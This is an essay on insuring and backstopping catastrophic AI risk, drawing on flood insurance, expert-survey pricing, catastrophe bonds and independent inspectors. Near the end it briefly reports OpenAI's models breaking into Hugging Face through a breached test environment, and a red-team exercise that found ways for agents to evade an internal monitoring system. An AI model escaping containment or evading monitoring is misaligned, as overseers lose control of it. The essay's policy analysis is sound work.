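The flood programme owed the Treasury $22.5 billion by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026), even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Since 2005 it has paid $2.8 billion in principal and $6.2 billion in interest. GAO thinks FEMA is unlikely ever to repay the current debt. Repaying it over 30 years would take about $1.9 billion a year, which would require a 60% surcharge on every policyholder in the first year.

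The debt is a less reliable measure of underpricing than the shortfall. Congress never meant the programme to save enough for the worst floods, so it would sometimes have borrowed even with fair prices. But fair prices would have given it a better chance of paying the money back.

Low public prices also keep private insurers away. GAO found that the programme's premiums were generally lower than a private insurer would need to make a profit. An owner who switches to a private policy may also lose eligibility for a discount if they later return to the programme. A public AI insurer with similarly low prices could prevent the private market that its supporters hope to encourage.

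### Ten states sue over the new prices

In 2023 ten states with Republican attorneys general sued to overturn the new pricing, arguing that it had unfairly raised the cost of insurance. Residents of Louisiana, which leads the case, hold about 400,000 policies, mostly in low- and middle-income areas along the coast, and some face increases of thousands of dollars. Idaho, Montana and North Dakota also joined, though they have only about 14,000 policies combined (Frank 2026, *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs*).

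The new pricing is still in place. FEMA began work on it in Donald Trump's first term, Trump postponed it until after the 2020 election, and Joe Biden's administration introduced it. In July 2026 Trump's Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the states' lawsuit, repeating many of the Biden administration's arguments. Priest would probably not have expected two rival administrations to defend charging voters higher premiums.

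Congress has been less willing to give up the discounts. In 2023 GAO recommended replacing them with aid, paid for openly in the federal budget, for people who couldn't afford the full price. Congress had not passed such a law by February 2026. *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Congress has instead kept the programme going through 36 short-term extensions since the 2017 fiscal year. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, FEMA could not sell or renew any policies, and its borrowing limit fell from more than $30 billion to $1 billion.

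Unlike Louisiana's homeowners, frontier labs could not argue that they can't afford high premiums, but they might argue that high premiums would help foreign competitors. A handful of companies facing bills of hundreds of millions of dollars would have good reason to make that argument forcefully.

### Do insured owners take less care?

Underpriced insurance could increase flood damage by making owners less careful or by leading people to build more houses where floods happen. The evidence for the first effect is weak. In *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (2017), Paul Hudson, Wouter Botzen and colleagues applied four statistical models to surveys of German and American households facing two kinds of natural disaster. They found no sign that insured people had prepared less than uninsured people.

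This may be because cautious people both buy insurance and protect their houses. If so, insurance could still make a household somewhat less careful, and the comparison wouldn't show it. The four models reduce this problem, but a survey can't eliminate it the way an experiment that assigned insurance at random could.

Homeowners, like the owners of buildings insured against terrorism, bear much of the harm themselves, so the result is weak evidence about labs that mainly endanger others. The American programme pays at most $250,000 for a house, so owners of expensive houses still bear part of the loss.

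Katherine Wagner's *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (2022) found that fewer than 60% of homeowners in high-risk flood zones had flood insurance, even though premiums were only about two-thirds of the expected cost of insuring them. Wagner also compared houses that faced different premiums and found that an owner's decision to insure depended partly on how well the house was already protected. Insured and uninsured houses may therefore have differed in protection before anyone bought a policy, so such a difference can't by itself prove moral hazard.

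Wagner's finding also suggests that accurate pricing is harder when insurance is voluntary. Many owners already refuse a policy priced at two-thirds of its cost, so raising the price to the full cost will drive more away. ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don't have it* (2026) reports that fewer people are buying flood insurance even as climate change increases the risk. Those who drop out pay no premiums and may need disaster aid later. A government that wanted to charge AI labs risk-based premiums would have the same reason to make the insurance compulsory.

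### More people in the path of floods

There is better evidence that the programme increased the number of people exposed to floods. In *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?* (2024), Abigail Peralta and Jonathan Scott compared population changes in communities that joined the programme in different years. They found that it raised the population of flood-prone areas by a few per cent.

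Total damage can rise even if owners become more careful. Suppose 1,000 houses each suffer an average of $2,000 of flood damage a year. The programme's building rules cut that average to $1,800, but cheap insurance leads people to build 200 more houses. Total damage rises from $2 million to $2.16 million a year.

Some of those people might have come anyway if they expected free disaster aid, and they may value living by the water more than the extra damage costs. But if the premium is too low, they don't have to weigh one against the other. Public cover for AI could have the same effect if labs tested each model as carefully as before but released more of them. The flood evidence supports this worry more than the fear that an insured lab would neglect its tests.

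### Asking experts for the price

FEMA can compare its simulations with records of real floods. Nobody can do this for an AI system that shuts down a power grid. In 2024 Trout proposed that the government ask experts how likely such disasters are and pay them in a way that rewards honest answers. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Any developer training a model above a certain size must take part. The government measures size by the computing power used, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it.
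2. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
3. Every year or so, the agency asks experts how likely each disaster is for a model of a given size. The experts include the developers themselves.
4. The agency multiplies the chances by the harms to set a fee, which the developer pays for each training run.
5. The government covers the losses if a disaster happens.
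6. The fees help to pay for safety research.

Trout's proposal is a direct indemnity, not a reinsurance backstop. Trout deliberately leaves out private insurers so that the developer pays the government's price directly. Trout also prefers this fee to Weil's proposed punitive damages, because courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety.

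The survey would use a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is:

ln(share of experts who gave the answer ÷ average share that experts predicted)

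Suppose the agency asks whether a certain disaster has at least a 1% chance of happening in the next year.

| Answer | Experts who gave it | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 40% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Less than 1% | 60% | 75% | −0.22 |

The minority answer wins here because more experts gave it than their colleagues expected. Experts also earn points for predicting the other answers accurately.

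Experts do best by answering honestly because they reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will suspect that some colleagues have seen them too, and that people who haven't will underestimate how many are alarmed. The expert should therefore expect the honest answer to be surprisingly common. This reasoning works only if the expert believes most others will be honest.

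Trout sees two other advantages. A developer can reveal that its private tests suggest a high risk without handing over the tests, and a survey should cost the government less than inspecting every lab.

### How the survey could go wrong

Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Suppose 100 experts, including one developer, honestly put the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster at 1%, and the agency uses their average to set the developer's fee at $5 billion. If the developer answered zero instead, its fee would fall by $50 million. The agency would have to pay it more than $50 million to get an honest answer.

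Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. A developer that lied would then lower only its competitors' fees. But if five developers agreed to answer zero, each would still save about $200 million because of the other four answers. Trout would fine developers for colluding, reward whistleblowers and ensure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. Finding enough independent experts could be hard, because many people who understand frontier models work for the labs, hope to, or depend on them for research money and access.

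Honest experts can also be wrong. The scoring rule compares their answers with one another, and there is no record of disasters to correct a mistake most of them share. Official estimates of the risk of serious reactor accidents were once about 50 times lower than nuclear insurers' prices implied. Trout acknowledges the scoring rule needs more testing.

A more basic weakness is what the fee measures. Trout criticises the fees nuclear operators paid for federal indemnity because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. But Trout recommends basing the AI fee on a model's computing power. Two labs that trained equally large models would owe the same, even if one had much better safeguards. Such a fee could discourage labs from building very large models, but it would reward care only if experts also judged each lab's precautions.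 The experts would need reliable information about those precautions, so the survey would lose some of its cost advantage over inspection.

### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use a formula called quadratic financing to share out money for safety research. Labs choose which projects to support, and the government adds more when several labs support the same one. The government calculates a project's total funding by taking the square root of each contribution, adding the roots and squaring the result.

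If one lab gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four labs give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The larger subsidy makes sense because research that helps four labs is worth more to the industry than any one of them would pay.

A lab could exploit the formula by splitting its $4 million among four front organisations, which would turn it into $16 million. Trout therefore wants safeguards against fraud and against labs that agree to fund one another's projects.

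A law that collects money for prevention doesn't guarantee that the government will spend it. The flood programme funds grants for protecting flood-prone buildings mainly from its own revenue, although Congress added $3.5 billion in 2021. In January 2025 FEMA offered $600 million of these grants, then withdrew the offer in February. Policyholders had kept paying, but Horn found no new awards for the 2024, 2025 or 2026 grant years.

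### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds let investors take on a risk that insurers don't want. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using them for AI. A lab sets up a separate company, which issues the bond and holds the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the lab pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a disaster specified in the bond happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the losses instead of being returned to them.

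The coupon would vary with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each lab's safety practices, so a careful lab would pay less than a careless one. A fee based only on model size would not reflect a lab's conduct.

Investors would want a return far above their expected losses. The proposal assumes average losses of 2% of the money at risk each year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate for uncertainty, which gives a coupon of 10–14%. At that rate, five labs each spending $10 million a year could buy $350–500 million of cover in total. The proposal suggests the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years.

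At the initial size, the bonds would have little effect on safety spending. With a 10% coupon, each lab's $10 million would buy $100 million of cover. A poor safety rating that raised the coupon to 14% would cost the lab only another $4 million a year. AI Frontiers says frontier labs already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. With $1 billion of cover per lab, the same increase would cost $40 million a year, which managers would be more likely to notice.

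The index could also become too lenient. AI Frontiers compares it to a credit rating, but before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Labs would have a similar interest in a lenient index, especially if they could influence who ran it.

Deciding when the bond should pay is difficult too. If it paid after a court ruling, the court would settle who caused the harm, but victims might wait years. If it paid after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, victims would be paid sooner, but the payment might not match the harm. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a certain total. Nobody would then have to prove which lab was responsible, but a lab would gain less from being safer than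 its competitors.

A small market could also produce unreliable prices. An AI disaster would probably also push down AI companies' shares, so investors who already owned them would want a higher coupon or stay away. Others could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. AI Frontiers argues that failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that the risk was higher than people had assumed. Failure to sell them might equally mean that few investors knew how to judge the risk.

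A government could use the coupons on catastrophe bonds to set its own premiums for a backstop, charging more to labs that investors considered dangerous. The coupons would help it rank labs by risk, but they would be of little use for estimating the losses the backstop would cover, because investors lose nothing more once a disaster has used up the bond's principal.

### If Congress capped the premium

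The 18% limit on annual increases in flood premiums would do more damage if Congress copied it for AI, because the risk could grow much faster. Suppose a lab starts with a fair premium of $1 billion a year and its risk doubles every year. After three years the fair premium would be $8 billion, but the government could charge only $1.64 billion. If the lab then halved its risk, it would still pay $1.64 billion.

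Catastrophe bonds are harder to underprice in this way, because investors would refuse to buy them if a law held the coupon too low. The lab would then have no cover, and legislators would face pressure to have the government provide it at the price investors had rejected.

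## Tying eligibility to verified safety practices

Safety conditions could replace much of the incentive that a backstop removes, provided that inspectors can check the practices that prevent disasters. The flood programme gives some reason to rely on conditions more than on premiums, since it undercharged for decades while most towns accepted its building rules. The government could similarly cover an AI lab's largest losses on the condition that the lab protects its models from theft, contains them during tests and monitors what they do.

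A government could enforce such conditions in four ways. It could refuse to cover labs that fail them. It could charge each lab a premium based on its safety grade. It could compensate victims in every case, then recover the money from a lab that broke the rules. Or it could fine labs for violations before any accident happens.

In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster, the lab could pay at most $300 billion, and a free backstop for losses above $50 billion raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.33% to 2%.

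### Cover only for labs that pass

Suppose the government covers only labs that spend $2.30 billion a year on effective precautions, the best amount for society. The lab would accept, because its precautions and remaining risk would cost it $2.40 billion a year, compared with $2.79 billion outside the scheme. The government could require about $2.7 billion of precautions a year before the lab opted out, so free cover can lead to more safety than the lab would have chosen with no backstop.

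However, the lab would do only what the condition required, because another dollar of precautions would save it only 10 cents. If half of the required spending went to paperwork that prevented nothing, the chance of a disaster would be 0.63%, nearly twice what it was without a backstop. At least 78% of the spending would have to be effective for the lab to be as safe as it was without a backstop.

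A lab that could pay only $50 billion would gain nothing from cover above that amount, so it would join only if the law required it to.

The United States requires a licence for commercial space launches and offers federal cover for some of the harm they cause. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the danger to the public before granting a licence. Under a 1988 law, the company must also insure against harm to outsiders. The required amount is the largest loss that the FAA thinks has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening, up to $500 million. The government may pay the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989, though Congress would first have to provide the money. The government will not pay for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct.

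It is hard to tell whether this indemnity changed how carefully companies launch rockets, because they need the licence whether or not the government covers them, and an exploding rocket destroys their own product. The required amount of insurance can also fall out of date. The GAO found in 2012 that the FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million, a figure it had used since 1988.

The SAFETY Act of 2002, which CSIS cites as a precedent for AI, protects companies that sell antiterrorism products and services. If the Department of Homeland Security approves a product, the Act caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, but doesn't provide a backstop. A stronger form of approval, called certification, also gives the seller a defence that fails only if the seller deceived the department when applying.

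Hundreds of products have gained approval, so companies are clearly willing to let government inspectors examine their products in return for protection from lawsuits. The approvals don't show that the products improved, because the companies with the best products may have been the most likely to apply. The best-known attempt to use the protection in court followed the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. The hotel company MGM Resorts argued that its security contractor's certification protected it too, but it settled with the victims for up to $800 million before a court ruled on the argument. Approvals also last five to eight years, which is far too long for a frontier model.

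### Charging by safety grade

A safety grade can reward a lab for going beyond the minimum. For example, if each grade corresponds to a different chance of disaster, the government could charge each lab a premium equal to the government's expected loss from covering that lab.

| Grade | Yearly chance of disaster | Lab's premium |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | $4.5 billion |
| B | 0.5% | $2.25 billion |
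| A | 0.25% | $1.13 billion |

To move up a grade, the lab must halve the chance of a disaster, which costs another $0.69 billion a year in precautions. Going from C to B saves $2.25 billion in premiums, and going from B to A saves another $1.12 billion, so the lab would aim for an A. Pool Re similarly offers discounts for secure buildings.

The same savings give the lab a reason to mislead whoever awards the grade. If spending $100 million on preparing a model for its tests could turn a B into an A, that would be much cheaper than spending $690 million on real precautions. Tying premiums more closely to grades would strengthen this incentive, because a higher grade would save the lab more.

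The government could instead vary the retention, so that a lab with a poor grade paid more of any loss. This would avoid large yearly bills, but it would have no effect on a lab that could not pay even the lower retention.

### Paying the victims and billing the lab

If the government refuses to pay for a disaster because the lab that caused it broke its conditions, the victims bear part of the loss. If the loss were $500 billion and the lab could pay only $300 billion, many innocent victims would together go without the other $200 billion. Even Priest doubts that governments could give up disaster aid, and a lab that expects the government to pay in the end has little reason to fear a cancelled policy.

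The threat would also worry the private insurers in the layers below, because they could not rely on government cover that might disappear because of something their customer had hidden.

A government can avoid this problem by compensating victims in every case and deciding separately who should bear the cost. When it pays the victims, it takes over their legal claims against the lab (subrogation). It gives up its claim to anything above the $50 billion retention if the lab met the safety conditions. Otherwise, it sues for whatever the lab has left, up to $250 billion. The threat is credible because suing would return money to taxpayers without hurting any victims.

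American oil spill law comes close to this design. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can compensate people harmed by a spill and then recover the money from the company responsible. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 normally caps the company's liability, but removes the cap if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety rule. A company can therefore lose its cap while victims can still claim from the fund, up to the fund's own limit.

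This would deter a frontier lab only if the lab put the chance that the government would recover everything it had left above about 61%. If the lab put that chance at 50%, ignoring the conditions would cost it an average of $2.25 billion a year, less than the $2.40 billion that complying would cost. It would then spend only $1.25 billion a year on safety, and the chance of a disaster would be 0.57%.

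That may be too much to expect, because the government would have to reconstruct the accident, prove that the lab broke a condition, and collect from a company whose value might have collapsed.

### Fines before an accident

A government can fine a lab for breaking a condition even if no accident happens. The US Energy Department has had this power over its nuclear contractors since 1988. Their federal indemnity covers even accidents caused by gross negligence, so the threat of damages gives them very little reason to be careful. Congress therefore let the department fine them up to $100,000 a day for each violation of its nuclear safety rules.

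The department did not publish its procedures for imposing the fines until 1993. The law also excused certain nonprofit contractors, including the university that ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, until Congress changed the rule in 2005.

There is little direct evidence that the fines made contractors more careful. If the fines worked, safety should have improved faster at the sites whose contractors had to pay them, but production plants and research laboratories differ in many other ways, so this comparison would be weak evidence. The department can also reduce a contractor's fee or choose another company when the contract ends, and either could matter more than a fine.

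For AI labs, fines could be most useful as an addition to the recovery rule. When the lab in the example expects a 50% chance of recovery, it saves $150 million a year by ignoring its conditions. A fine of $1 million a day would total $365 million a year, so complying would be cheaper if the lab thought an inspector had at least a 41% chance of catching it. Without the recovery rule, the same fine would be much too small, because ignoring the conditions would save the lab $1.4 billion a year.

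### Who could inspect a lab?

All four designs require someone to find out what a lab is doing. That could be an independent verification organisation (IVO), Fathom's idea for a private body that a government licenses to check AI systems against safety goals.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 to test this approach. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a pilot programme in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. According to CSIS, the pilot starts in July 2027 and is voluntary for companies. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in its favour if it is sued.

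Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, would offer a larger reward. Courts would presume that a developer was not liable for the kinds of harm an IVO had checked. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or evidence that the developer had misled the IVO or hidden a serious risk it discovered later. A lenient inspection could therefore protect an unsafe lab from liability.

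In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an IVO. In July, they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require this only of very large developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines these as developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Other developers that spend at least $1 billion would need only a yearly audit.

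LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. At least one lab wants some form of inspection. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic has presented a draft law that would require AI companies to let independent evaluators review their models routinely.

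AIUC sells insurance only to companies that meet AIUC-1, its safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. Some private insurance therefore already depends on verified safety, but it covers businesses' AI products, not what happens inside a frontier lab.

Inspectors have also started working inside two of the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

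| Inspector | What it can examine | What it can publish or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's IVOs, from July 2027 | AI deployments that companies choose to submit | Verification that counts as evidence in court |
| Ohio's IVOs, if the bill passes | AI systems, for particular kinds of risk | Verification that creates a presumption against liability |
| Federal IVOs, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Unredacted records, staff and systems at the largest labs, including models used only inside them | A report to the government at least every six months, with a redacted copy for the public |
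| AIUC-1 evaluators | AI agents whose makers want AIUC's insurance | Results that decide whether a company gets certification |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee could see | Its own reports, with narrow redactions but no veto by Anthropic |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Whatever each agreement covers | Their own reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential details and request delays |

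None of these arrangements is tied to a public backstop. The embedded evaluators probably have the best view of a lab's daily work, but they are there because the labs invited them. A backstop could require labs to admit such evaluators as a condition of eligibility.

### Choosing and paying the inspector

Under most of these plans, the lab would choose and pay the independent verification organisation (IVO) that judges it. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) expects IVOs to behave like the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a lab can shop around until it finds a lenient one. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, failed in 2026, but Weil expects similar bills to follow.

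CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public licence. The Connecticut and Ohio measures both bar an IVO's staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them. Ohio's measure would also withdraw the legal protection from a developer that misled its verifier. An insurer that relied on an IVO's findings would still risk its own money.

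These rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an inspector with no shares in a lab may still be lenient to win next year's contract. Weil also doubts that the government could police IVOs. To know that an IVO had been too lenient, officials would need much of the expertise they were hiring IVOs to provide.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would both strengthen and weaken IVOs' incentives to be thorough. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the lab failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report every weakness they find, perhaps including trivial ones. But the bill also makes them immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so an IVO that missed an obvious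 danger would not have to compensate anyone.

Weil would have the companies that sell labs their compulsory insurance verify the labs' safety practices, because those companies would lose money if they made a mistake. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing body that supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) often cite, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when its judgments were wrong.

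Weil's proposal is convincing for losses that insurers can pay, but a backstop covers losses too large for them. He says that for extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the largest risks.

A simpler remedy is for the government to choose the inspector. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Some factories received a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely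 to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories then polluted less.

This is better evidence than any of the American precedents offers, because factories were chosen at random for the new system. It may not fully apply to AI. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a lab's safeguards are good enough. Few organisations can inspect a frontier lab, which would also make it less useful to assign inspectors at random.

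### What a passed inspection proves

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a lab that promised little could pass every year. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that a similar rule in New York's RAISE Act rewards developers for writing frameworks they are unlikely to breach.

IVOs would have a harder task, because the FRONTIER Act would also make them judge whether the framework was adequate. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares this to an "independent crash test". Crash tests work well because engineers know what a collision does to a car, but the bill has no comparable measure for AI. According to Trahan's office, a lab's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh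 its catastrophic risk. A lab that expected its model to cure many diseases could use this standard to justify a considerable risk of catastrophe.

Inspections also go out of date. At the rate Trout and colleagues estimate, the tasks that AI agents can complete become almost three times longer between six-monthly reports and eight times longer between yearly audits. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this by requiring an IVO to report within seven days if it decides that an earlier finding no longer holds. Weil suggests that insurers reassess a lab whenever it starts a new frontier training run or releases a model's weights. Stetler proposes conditions that change with the technology, which could also help, but a lab can't plan for rules that change every few months.

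Even an up-to-date test may reveal little about rare disasters. An evaluator would need about three million trials without a dangerous failure to be 95% sure that a model fails dangerously less than once in a million tasks. Those trials would still not be enough if the model behaved differently in ordinary use, or if the disaster depended on a situation that nobody had thought to test.

Inspecting a lab's defences is easier than predicting what a model will do. Weil argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as protecting models from theft and containing them during tests, would also make catastrophes less likely. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the failures included weak safeguards and a breached test environment. Weil expects the worst accidents to begin the same way.

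METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) is an encouraging example of this kind of inspection. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

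A checklist that covered only whether OpenAI had a monitoring system might have missed both problems. The case also suggests that inspection can change what a lab does without a fine or a premium. However, OpenAI had agreed to the test and might have been less helpful if its insurance had depended on the result.

### Making the other labs pay

Frontier labs could provide the top layer of coverage instead of taxpayers. Under shared residual liability, which Friedman proposed in 2025, the other labs would help pay for a catastrophe that one of them caused. Weil compares this to the nuclear industry's retrospective premiums.

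The resemblance is incomplete if "residual" means what remains after the lab responsible has paid all it can. With four labs, the one that caused the $500 billion disaster would pay its full $300 billion, and the other three would pay about $67 billion each. Victims would be paid in full. The lab responsible would have as much to lose as it does with no backstop, so its safety spending would stay at $1.79 billion a year. It would spend only $1.18 billion under the earlier scheme that split everything above $50 billion equally.

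The other labs would also have the expertise and a strong financial reason to inspect their competitor. But they would need access to some of its secrets, and competition law might restrict what they could agree to.

The arrangement has a serious weakness if the labs are very unequal. A start-up with $1 billion could cause a $500 billion disaster and leave its competitors to pay the other $499 billion, so established labs would press the government to keep newcomers out. An AI disaster could also make every lab's shares fall just when they all had to raise money. Weil presents public backstops as a further option for large harms, and some public money might still be necessary.

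### One possible design

The following scheme combines a high retention, shared liability, assigned inspectors and recovery after a breach. The dollar amounts are illustrative.

1. **Who joins.** Cover is compulsory for every developer that meets the FRONTIER Act's highest size threshold. Each buys at least $2 billion of outside insurance, as Trout proposes.
2. **Retention.** A lab and its insurer pay for a disaster up to two-thirds of what the lab could afford, according to a yearly review of its finances. In the example, this is $200 billion.
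3. **Industry layer.** The other covered labs pay the next $60 billion between them.
4. **Government layer.** The government pays the rest and charges each lab a yearly fee that rises with how widely it deploys its models.
5. **Conditions.** Labs must protect their model weights, contain models during tests, monitor the agents they use internally, rehearse an emergency shutdown and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
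6. **Verifier.** The government assigns each lab a licensed IVO, replaces it every two years and pays it from a levy on all the labs. The IVO can see everything an employee can. It reports to the government and the insurers, and the other labs receive a version without trade secrets. Violations cost up to $1 million a day.
7. **Recovery.** Victims receive compensation in every case. If the lab broke a condition, the government and the other labs can recover what they paid from its remaining assets, unless the lab proves that the breach made no difference.

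The high retention makes the conditions easier to enforce. Suppose the conditions are as effective as $2.30 billion a year of good precautions, and private insurers fully reflect the lab's conduct in its premium. A lab that saw a 50% chance of recovery would then save about $93 million a year by ignoring the conditions. A yearly fine of $365 million would cancel that saving if inspectors had at least a 26% chance of catching the violation. With a $50 billion retention, inspectors would need at least a 41% chance.

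The retention also limits the harm if verification fails completely. The lab would still have $200 billion at stake, so the yearly chance of a disaster would be 0.5%. That is higher than with no backstop, but a quarter of the chance under a free backstop that starts at $50 billion.

The weakest part of this design is its list of conditions. Inspectors can check whether a lab secures its models and monitors its agents, but nobody knows how much these practices reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A lab could meet every condition and still release a model that failed in a way no one had tested for. The lab would owe its $200 billion, but the government could not claim the rest from it because the lab had not breached any condition.
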